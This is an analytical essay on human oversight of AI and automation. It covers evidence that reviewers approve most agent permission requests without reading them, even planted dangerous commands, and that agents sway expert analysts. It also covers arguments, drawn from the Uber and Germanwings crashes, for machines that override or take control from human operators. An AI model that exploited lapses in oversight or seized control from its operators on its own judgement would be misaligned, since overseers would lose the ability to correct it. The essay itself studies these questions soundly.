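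In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined a different danger, in which a machine that used to work well gets steadily worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart-sound recordings each as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were told beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In that last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

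Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the machine was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct only when they overruled it. They rejected its advice more often than they took it, but guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Few of them realised that the machine was failing. After the experiment, 12.5% said unprompted that it had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

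Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people think about a case first, so that they treat the advice as one more piece of evidence. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group was less accurate than the group that saw the advice first (52% against 65%).

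Their initial, unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so in the last block they were giving up correct answers for the machine's wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial answers had also fallen sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame disagreements on themselves. That would explain why thinking first was not enough, since people who no longer believe their own answer are unlikely to keep it when the machine disagrees.

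The experiment has limits. The blocks always came in the same order, a real malfunction might be less extreme, and a doctor would normally have the patient's other signs and symptoms. It is also hard to separate the effect of the mismatched picture from that of the wrong advice. But the participants were in a quiet room with no patients waiting and could replay every recording, so some of the usual explanations for poor supervision don't apply.

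### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, editing files and running commands. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps. The user then has to judge many actions they did not plan, in quick succession, while pursuing their own goal.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to this arrangement. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer": the longer people supervise agents, the more they lose the attention, expertise and critical judgement that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can reward agents for sounding that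 way, which makes careless approval even more likely.

Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots, and from developers' descriptions of their own work. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential danger and do not measure it. Laboratories and cloud companies hold the more direct evidence about approval, but they also have a commercial interest in needing less approval.

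Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. So the company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

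Fatigue explains some of the missed errors. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But 17% is already very low, so most of the failure was present before anyone had time to get tired.

Some of the neglect may be a reasonable use of time. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *d* the chance that careful reading reveals it, *L* the resulting loss and *c* the cost of reading. Reading carefully pays only if

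*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.5 and a loss of $500, reading a request saves 25 cents on average, which isn't worth a minute of a programmer's time. If the command would wipe out a database worth $100,000, reading the request saves $50 on average. But the habit of approving requests without reading them, formed when the possible losses are small, carries over to requests with large possible losses, which look much the same on the screen.

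Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic was promoting this classifier as a replacement for manual approval and doesn't say how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk. Users with something at stake might be more careful, though many choose to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

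Experienced users still supervise their agents. Anthropic's usage measurements from February 2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), showed that users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns when they were new and about 9% once they had experience, even as they let it run more often without approving each step. They were moving from being "in the loop", where they approve each step, to being "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. The higher rate may mean that they had learned when to step in, or only that an agent running freely gives people more to interrupt. It does not measure how many errors they missed.

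Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Brandwine was describing a general pattern, and the report of his interview gives no measurements. Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026) points out that Amazon sells the services on which companies run agents, and that human approval slows those agents down. The planted-command test is better evidence of the same decline.

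Unlike refusing a dangerous command, much expert work requires choosing between defensible options, and the person is supposed to contribute judgement. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much of that judgement remains the person's own. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend or discontinue an advice service for farms. Each specialist had to make four choices during the analysis, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable answers. A coin flip decided which answer Claude Code would favour. Claude Code argued for that answer honestly, and the specialists did not know about the coin flip.

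Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, more than half of participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

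Both options were defensible, so the 86% measures deference rather than error. Deference may have been sensible, since the agent improved the work in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less certain than its effect on the four choices. Its preference shifted the specialists' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

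If twenty analysts use the same model and reach the same conclusion, their organisation may believe it has twenty independent opinions, even though a preference built into the model determined most of them. An auditor would seldom discover this by asking the analysts.

### Can better design, training and rest restore oversight?

People may be capable of supervising machines but have been given a bad job, which designers should improve. Bainbridge partly held this view. Her proposals included a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, alarms that check other alarms, and automation that fails obviously instead of gradually. She also wanted computers to decide at a pace and by methods that an operator could follow, even if these were not the most technically efficient.

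Mitchell and colleagues offer a longer list of safeguards for AI agents. Developers could require users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions for a person to review together, and ask for approval only on decisions that need human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

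Tests of such measures have had mixed results. Earlier experiments in Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, though people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The heart-sound experiment found no such benefit. The specialists who abandoned a position when Claude Code disagreed had also formed a view first, which is another reason to doubt that these measures work. Committing to an answer first may help people who would otherwise skip the thinking, but not those who think the problem through and then defer to the machine.

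Explaining a machine's predictions may not help people catch its errors. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* gave clinicians predictions from an AI model with a systematic bias, and showed some of them an explanation of each prediction. In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, a physician outside the study remarked that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm to the clinicians' accuracy. An explanation also has to be checked, and a reader who is short of time or confidence may take it as another reason to agree.

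General training in AI has not removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined doctors who could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of teaching on how such models work and how to spot their errors. Each diagnosed six cases. Half could consult error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The errors still drew the trained physicians towards wrong answers. Because everyone had received the teaching, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

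Knowledge of the work itself may help more than knowledge of AI. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced. Anthropic found in data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people with expertise in the subject recovered more easily from the agent's errors. But automation may erode this expertise, which is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, where people intervene least often, might need the greatest investment in training.

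Asking people to make fewer decisions looks promising, although the evidence is indirect. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may read plans more carefully because they come up less often and matter more. They may also reject plans for reasons of taste that don't apply to a routine command, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors they catch. The planted-command test gives a more definite limit on how much rest could help. Even if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, the refusal rate would have risen only to about 17%.

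An employer can test whether reviewers are still reviewing by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors need not have that effect if reviewers know about the practice and are told the result each time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

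Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Others argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives some support to the idea that people adapt. Neither side has yet followed the same users for years and measured how many serious errors they catch.

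The remaining option is to move some of the checking to other people or to machines. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can see results from thousands of patients, are better placed than a busy doctor to notice that a system is getting worse. Anthropic has its classifier do routine checks but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator. She wrote that the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

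## What is the case for giving machines a larger part in team decisions?

People fail when they operate machines as well as when they supervise them, and a machine that is already running could watch for such failures. Fitts and his colleagues suggested this in 1951. The fullest modern version comes from William Lawless, who teaches mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, and from Ranjeev Mittu, Donald Sofge and others at the US Naval Research Laboratory. They want machines to warn people, object to their decisions and sometimes take control, which is the strong sense of "machine in the loop". Lawless's *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* (2022) cites as one reason the need for decisions that are faster, more accurate and safer than people can make alone, with examples from banking to hypersonic missiles.

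### The argument in five steps

Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, made most of the argument in a short editorial. Lawless, in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), added detail about what the machine should do. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The best teams are interdependent, meaning that each member's best action depends on what the others do.
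2. A machine that trains in a team with people learns their roles as well as its own.
3. It can therefore notice when a person is failing in a role, through inattention, incapacity or malice.
4. It should then tell the person, object to the decision, or put the system into a safe state.
5. People should allow machines to do this, because it would save lives.

The 2019 editorial applies this to a train whose driver lets it reach an unsafe speed, an airliner whose co-pilot tries to crash it, and a fighter whose pilot blacks out in a tight turn. It also cites Gill Pratt, Toyota's head of research, who wanted cars to have a "guardian angel" that leaves the driver in control almost all the time but steps in when the driver is drunk or distracted. Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, adds the example of an F-35 fighter that flew for about 60 miles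 after its pilot ejected in 2023.

The first step rests on research about human teams. *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2019) reports the US National Academy of Sciences' conclusion that people working interdependently outperform the same people working separately, and that the best teams are the most interdependent. But interdependence also spreads failure. In a small restaurant with a cook, a waiter and a cashier, everyone stops if the cook does, whereas if one of three people with separate food stalls stops, the other two can carry on. Interdependence is an advantage only if the members can notice a failure and make up for it, so the first step depends on the third.

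The second and third steps are partly predictions. In 2022 Lawless expected machines to be able to recognise complacent or malicious teammates within a few years. Lawless and Moskowitz wrote in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* (2025) that machines were becoming more capable but were not yet competent at the mix of language and behaviour that teamwork requires. Some failures are also much easier to detect than others. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away from the road, but not whether a pilot who starts a descent means to land.

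The fourth step covers actions that do very different amounts of harm when they are unnecessary. A needless chime is a small annoyance, while needless emergency braking on a fast road can cause a crash. A machine can therefore give a warning on weaker evidence than it needs to take over.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, since her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

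The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's computer had calculated and when. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system computed | What the operator did |
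|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing about Herzberg yet | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the system labelled her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system assumed to be stationary | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other"; the predicted path was either stationary or along the next lane | Kept looking down |
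| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path; the system recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay, without braking for it or alerting the operator | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
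| 0.2 | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | The system disengaged | Began to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The system mispredicted Herzberg's path partly because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. If an object is 10 metres to the left of the car's path, then 8, then 6, the three positions together show that it is approaching. A program that keeps only the last position cannot calculate that movement. The system was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

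Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The system waited whenever avoiding a collision seemed to need very hard braking, and the engineers relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies in the meantime. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, as reported by Fortune (2018), "the system is not designed to alert the operator." According to the final account, an alarm did sound, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

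Lawless and colleagues, writing before the final investigation was complete, conclude that the car performed appropriately and faster than its operator, but failed to share with her what it had detected almost five seconds before she became aware of the danger. The timeline supports their criticism of the failure to share, but not their praise for the car. For most of those five seconds, the system wrongly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so it did not identify a danger to report.

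The system could have alerted the operator to its uncertainty. Its label for a single object ahead kept changing, and a chime triggered by such changes might have sounded nearly four seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated from braking tests that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as about two seconds before impact. The chime would therefore have left the operator a little under two seconds to look up, understand and brake. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system recognised the emergency, would have been too late for her to stop. The chime's value depends on how often harmless objects changed labels in the same way, because operators would learn to ignore a chime that sounded every few minutes for no reason.

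Better evidence for giving a machine authority comes from the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

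Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably. This is good evidence for the fourth step, that machines should sometimes act. It doesn't support the second step, because the Volvo system braked for obstacles without having trained with the operator or having any model of her role.

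A fairly simple system could also have noticed that the operator wasn't watching the road. A camera in the car was already recording her. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Uber could review such recordings afterwards but rarely did. After the crash, it installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

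Uber also put a second person back in the car. It had tested with two people until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. When it brought back the second person, it made several other changes, including keeping Volvo's automatic braking on and limiting tests to 25 mph, so we can't tell from its later record which change helped most.

Lawless attributes the death to a lack of interdependence, because the car and the operator worked separately. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The two explanations are compatible, but Lawless's explanation is a reason to build a new kind of machine teammate, while many of the failures the NTSB listed had ordinary remedies available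 at the time.

### What would have stopped Germanwings Flight 9525?

Unlike the Uber operator, who would probably have welcomed a warning, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 would have ignored one. On 24 March 2015, on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, he locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and let it fly the airliner into the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. French investigators concluded that he had acted deliberately.

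Lawless and colleagues propose that in such a case AI could put the aircraft into a safe mode. The AI would need terrain data, and airliners already carried maps and sensors that warned crews about terrain. It would also have to rule out a legitimate reason for the descent. Pilots descend quickly when a cabin loses pressure, for example, but they level off above the mountains. A computer could have compared the chosen altitude with the map and found that the flight path led into a mountain.

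At that point it would not have needed to know anything about the co-pilot's mind, because the right response is to pull up whether the pilot is suicidal, unconscious or confused. Trying to infer his intentions would have been less reliable, because pilots almost never crash on purpose. Suppose one flight in 50 million has a suicidal pilot, and a program detects every such pilot but wrongly flags one normal flight in a million. Over 50 million flights, it would raise one correct alarm and about 50 false ones.

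Pulling the aircraft up is easier than deciding who should control it afterwards. A system that protects an unconscious fighter pilot can return control once the danger has passed, because the pilot will want to fly safely. The Germanwings co-pilot would have started another descent. To save the passengers, the machine would have had to keep refusing control to a conscious, qualified pilot, and then either land the aircraft itself or hand it to somebody else. It would also have had to decide whether the man hammering on the cockpit door was the captain or a hijacker.

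A machine that can keep control from a pilot also needs accurate data. If a faulty sensor or a map error falsely indicates that the aircraft is about to hit a mountain, the lock that stops a suicidal pilot will also stop a sane one from correcting the mistake. Lawless wrote in 2024 that the technology to protect lives in this way was already available. That claim is plausible for the pull-up, which requires only data on the flight path and the terrain, but much less plausible for deciding who should fly next.

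### A bet about machines that authorise themselves

In 2019 the group turned its prediction into a bet, in a column of *AI Magazine* that collected wagers from researchers. On the question *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?*, Lawless bet that it would happen, Mittu bet that it wouldn't, and Sofge was the referee. Lawless later said the bet was based on a hunch that human-machine teams might operate autonomously within five years, which put the deadline in 2024. His 2024 account, in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, mentions the bet but names no winner.

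The column asked for predictions that a referee could judge "clearly and unambiguously", but this one is hard to judge because it depends on what "self-authorizing" means. If a machine authorises itself whenever it takes control without asking first, Lawless had nearly won when he made the bet, because the group's editorial in the same issue described takeover from unconscious fighter pilots as already becoming operational. If the machine must claim authority its designers never gave it, winning the bet would mean that something had gone badly wrong. Lawless and Mittu at least deserve credit for making a prediction in public, since Bollacker and Paritosh (2021) wrote in *AI Bookie* that researchers universally approved of scientific betting but hardly any of them offered a bet.

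### Does the entropy model support the argument?

Lawless's group also has a mathematical theory of why interdependent teams do well. It borrows the idea of entropy, which measures disorder in physics and uncertainty in information theory. In plain words, a team has a limited supply of energy. Some of it goes into holding the team together, for example by settling quarrels, clearing up misunderstandings and managing people who aren't needed. The rest goes into the work. The group calls the first kind of spending structural entropy production (SEP), and identifies a team's best performance with maximum entropy production (MEP). Lawless writes the trade-off as

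ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ *C*

where *C* is a constant. The form resembles the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, a comparison that the group makes often. Lawless takes it to mean that the best teams keep the first quantity low so that the second can be high. Read literally, the formula is odder than that. If the left-hand side can never fall below *C*, then a team with almost no internal friction must be highly productive. But two colleagues who get on perfectly may also do very little.

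Another part of the model is easier to check. In the 2019 paper on interdependence, Lawless describes a well-fitted team of two members, A and B, by the inequality

*S*(A,B) ≤ *S*(A) + *S*(B)

where *S*(A,B) is their joint entropy, or the uncertainty about what the pair is doing. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making soup or salad, and a waiter is equally likely to be carrying either. Each has an entropy of one bit, which is the uncertainty in a coin toss. If the two work independently, their joint entropy is two bits. If the waiter always carries what the cook has just made, it is one bit, because knowing what one is doing tells you what the other is doing.

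This inequality is a theorem about any two variables, so it can't distinguish good teams from bad ones. It holds even for a cook and a waiter who coordinate perfectly on the wrong order. Lawless describes dysfunctional teams by reversing the inequality, but joint entropy can never exceed the sum of the separate entropies. At most it equals that sum, when the team members are independent. If "entropy" instead means something physical, such as wasted energy, the inequality could be reversed, but somebody would have to measure that energy in real teams.

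The group's evidence measures other things. In 2017 the American oil company Exxon produced about as much oil as the Chinese company Sinopec with about an eighth of the employees. Lawless takes such differences as a sign that the best firms avoid redundant workers, and he reports a similar pattern for the armed forces of freer countries. Middle Eastern and North African countries with more schooling produced more patents. Among US Air Force fighter pilots, the amount of combat training predicted who would win in air combat, but classroom test scores didn't.

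The fighter pilot result modestly supports the idea that team members, perhaps including machines, should learn by practising. The other comparisons have many possible explanations. A state-owned company may employ people for reasons of social policy or do more kinds of work for each barrel of oil, and the size of an army depends on its country's enemies. None of the four findings comes from a team with a machine as a member.

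The model also fits badly with the group's own leading case. It implies that a team should have no more members than the job requires, because redundant members waste energy. Uber cut its team in this way when it removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's brakes, and the NTSB criticised both decisions for removing layers of safety. Lawless himself lists the disabled brakes among Uber's mistakes. He could reply that a backup isn't redundant when safety is part of the job, but the model gives no way to tell useful backups from useless ones before an accident. For now, the entropy trade-off is a metaphor for the harm friction does to a team, and the case for machine authority has to rest on other evidence.

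Lawless's work on voting bears more directly on machines that object. He compared two citizen boards that advised the US Department of Energy on cleaning up nuclear waste. The board at Hanford in Washington State sought consensus, and members complained that it couldn't agree on concrete recommendations. The board at Savannah River in South Carolina decided by majority vote and often asked the department to speed up the work. Lawless concludes that open disagreement followed by a vote makes better use of information, while a consensus rule lets a minority block everyone else. Two boards at very different sites are weak evidence. But if he is right, his conclusion supports letting a machine object without letting its objection alone stop the team.

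### Cooke and Klein on what teamwork requires

Nancy Cooke, a psychologist at Arizona State University who has written with Lawless, offers a firmer basis for studying mixed teams. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman and colleagues argued that a team's thinking is an activity, made up of what members tell, ask and correct while they work. They concluded that researchers should measure it in the team as a whole and in the setting where the team operates. An older approach explained good teams by the knowledge their members share, so a researcher could test each member, compare the answers and predict how well the team would do.

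In much of Cooke's research, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone together. The photographer may need the drone to fly lower when the navigator has just learned of a minimum height in that area. Even a crew of experts will fail if this news doesn't reach the pilot in time. To test a crew, an experimenter can change something during the mission and track whether the information reaches the person who needs it.

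The Uber car and its operator would have looked better in separate tests than they did as a team. The operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the car could detect an object more than five seconds ahead. A test of their communication would have exposed the silent delay. Individual ability still matters under Cooke's theory, because team members can't share information that none of them has. For most of the approach, neither the car nor the operator had recognised a pedestrian.

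The National Academies took a similar view in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force by a committee under Mica Endsley, whose experiment on automation failure was discussed earlier. The committee wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawless and Moskowitz, that a team's performance is not "decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". Natarajan and colleagues likewise advise judging the whole process and not the program alone. Lawless complains that the committee discussed interdependence without providing any physics. The study covers the state of the art and research needs, and it supports testing people and machines together more strongly than it supports giving machines more authority now.

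*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, discusses what a machine needs in order to be a good partner. It starts from joint activity, in which people depend on each other's actions and agree to coordinate them. When two people carry a sofa down a staircase, for example, each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do (mutual predictability) and to change what the other does, for instance by calling "stop" (directability). They also need common ground, such as both knowing that the stairs turn left at the bottom. And they have an unspoken agreement to keep coordinating, so a person who is losing their grip says so before letting go.

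The Uber team met few of these requirements. An operator who expected the car to brake for an obstacle would not have predicted that it would wait a second without warning her. She could redirect the car at any time by steering or braking, but the car could not redirect her attention early. The tablet between them showed the route and the car's movement, but not the object that the system kept relabeling. Each also stopped doing its part without signaling the other. The operator stopped watching the road, and the system left the emergency to her without sounding an alarm.

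These requirements can conflict with the wish for a more independent machine. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2021 review, holds that to count as a teammate, a machine must have a high level of agency, be able to communicate, and do work that depends on its partners' work. But the more a machine chooses for itself, the harder it may be to predict, and a machine that can overrule a person is by definition less directable. According to the review, the main difficulty with shared control of a car is deciding when to switch control and how to hand it over safely. A takeover system can remain predictable if it acts only at a fixed, published limit, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system does, but it then has less of the agency that the review considers necessary for a teammate.

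### Shneiderman's case for tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is a mistake to call machines teammates. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and later work, he argues that machines are tools and that designers should make them powerful while keeping people in control.

Shneiderman first disputes the idea behind Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, that more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate scales, which gives four combinations of high and low.

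| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera, lift |
| Low human control | Wind-up clock, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

More automation in digital cameras has given photographers more control over their pictures. The camera sets the focus and exposure in a fraction of a second, while the photographer still chooses the subject, sees a preview, changes the settings and deletes the failures.

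The camera is a favourable example because the photographer has time to preview the picture and a bad photograph does no harm. Nobody has time to preview an emergency stop, and Shneiderman's scheme allows for this by including airbags and pacemakers among the devices that should act without waiting for a person. He wants people to decide in advance where such automatic action belongs, and designers to test it thoroughly and keep records that investigators can examine after a failure.

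Shneiderman also objects to the picture of a person inside a machine's loop. He would reverse it to "humans in the group; computers in the loop". In a hospital, for example, the group is the doctors, nurses and managers who consult each other and are responsible for what happens to the patient. Computers supply them with measurements, predictions and alarms. This is close to what Natarajan and colleagues call AI in the loop, but Shneiderman puts more weight on the other people in the group, such as the colleague who may be a tired doctor's best safeguard.

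He gives two reasons for avoiding the word "teammate". It encourages designers to imitate people, when machines are most useful for things people can't do, such as searching millions of records or sensing in the dark. It also blurs responsibility, because a machine can't answer for a death. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a May 2026 review, gives some support to his view of how people relate to AI at work. People tend to see it as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with another person. But these attitudes don't settle how much a machine should do. The review also found that giving AI more autonomy is neither good nor bad in general, and that the outcome depends on how people and machines share control and on whether the person can stay aware of what is happening.

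### How each side answers the other

Lawless's best reply is that a tool needs someone to use it, so leaving control with a person who can't act leaves no one in control. The Uber operator was looking at her phone, a fighter pilot can black out, and the F-35 had nobody aboard.

Shneiderman can answer that the remedy in each case may still be a tool. An automatic brake works when the driver is distracted, but it is no more a teammate than an airbag is. People chose its limits, and the manufacturer is responsible for it. Both sides would have left Volvo's brakes switched on, so on this point they differ mainly in the words they use.

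The two sides differ more over dangers that no designer foresaw. Supporters of machine teammates can argue that fixed rules cover only the situations their designers anticipated, and Uber's engineers had not provided for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. A machine with a broader understanding of roads and people might have coped. The other side can reply that Uber fixed the fault by changing the rules. In the company's own simulation, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. A machine with broader discretion can also be wrong in unforeseen ways. Lawless and colleagues themselves retell the story of Petrov, who was right to doubt his computer.

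Supporters of treating machines as teammates have a fair answer to the objection about responsibility, which is that team members needn't have equal authority. A junior nurse may stop a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg, while the surgeon remains in charge of the operation. Shneiderman's objection still partly applies, because the nurse can explain herself afterwards and lose her job if she was reckless. If a machine stops the surgeon, the people who gave it that power have to answer for it.

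In the Germanwings case, the two sides still disagree over whether a machine may keep refusing commands from a conscious, qualified person who insists. Lawless would allow it when a pilot threatens lives. Shneiderman's emphasis on the group suggests an alternative, in which the aircraft pulls up by itself and people outside the cockpit then decide who should fly it. That would require a radio link through which someone on the ground could lock a pilot out of the controls, and a hijacker might be able to use that link without boarding the aircraft.

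## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

Adding a machine to a decision is worthwhile only if the decisions improve, whether the machine is a teammate or a tool. A hospital can test whether its doctors do better with a program than without one, and whether the doctors and the program together do better than the program alone. The second test is harder to pass.

### A person, a machine and a vote

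Suppose a person and a machine each label scans as healthy or diseased. The person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%. Their errors are independent, so a scan that misleads one is no more likely than any other scan to mislead the other. The cases then fall into four groups:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72% | 8% |
| Person wrong | 18% | 2% |

They disagree in 26% of cases (8% + 18%), and the machine is right in 69% of those (18 ÷ 26). The pair's accuracy depends on how it settles these disagreements:

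| Rule for disagreements | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| The person always has the last word | 80% |
| The person overrules the machine in half of them, at random | 85% |
| The machine always has the last word | 90% |
| The pair always picks the right side | 98% |

The pair does better than the machine alone only if it picks the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. It can do that if the person knows when their judgement is reliable. Suppose the person feels sure about half the scans and gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the others, which still averages 80%. If the machine is 90% accurate on both halves, and the person decides the sure cases while the machine decides the rest, the pair is right 92.5% of the time. Researchers call this complementarity, because the person and the machine are stronger on different cases.

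Adding a second person is another way to do better than the machine alone. Suppose two people, each right 80% of the time, take a majority vote with the machine, which is right 90% of the time. Both people are right in 64% of cases, which settles the vote. In another 32%, exactly one of them is right, and the machine's vote decides the outcome. The majority is therefore right in 64% + 28.8% = 92.8% of cases. The people correct the machine in 6.4% of cases and wrongly outvote it in 3.6%.

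### Shared errors and unequal votes

That gain of 2.8 points over the machine is fragile. Suppose the two people had the same teacher, and on a share *s* of the scans they reason identically and give the same answer, right or wrong. On those scans they always outvote the machine with what is really one opinion, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Overall accuracy becomes

0.928 − 0.128 · *s*

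When *s* is 10%, the vote is right 91.5% of the time. At 22%, the vote is no more accurate than the machine, and at 50% its accuracy falls to 86.4%.

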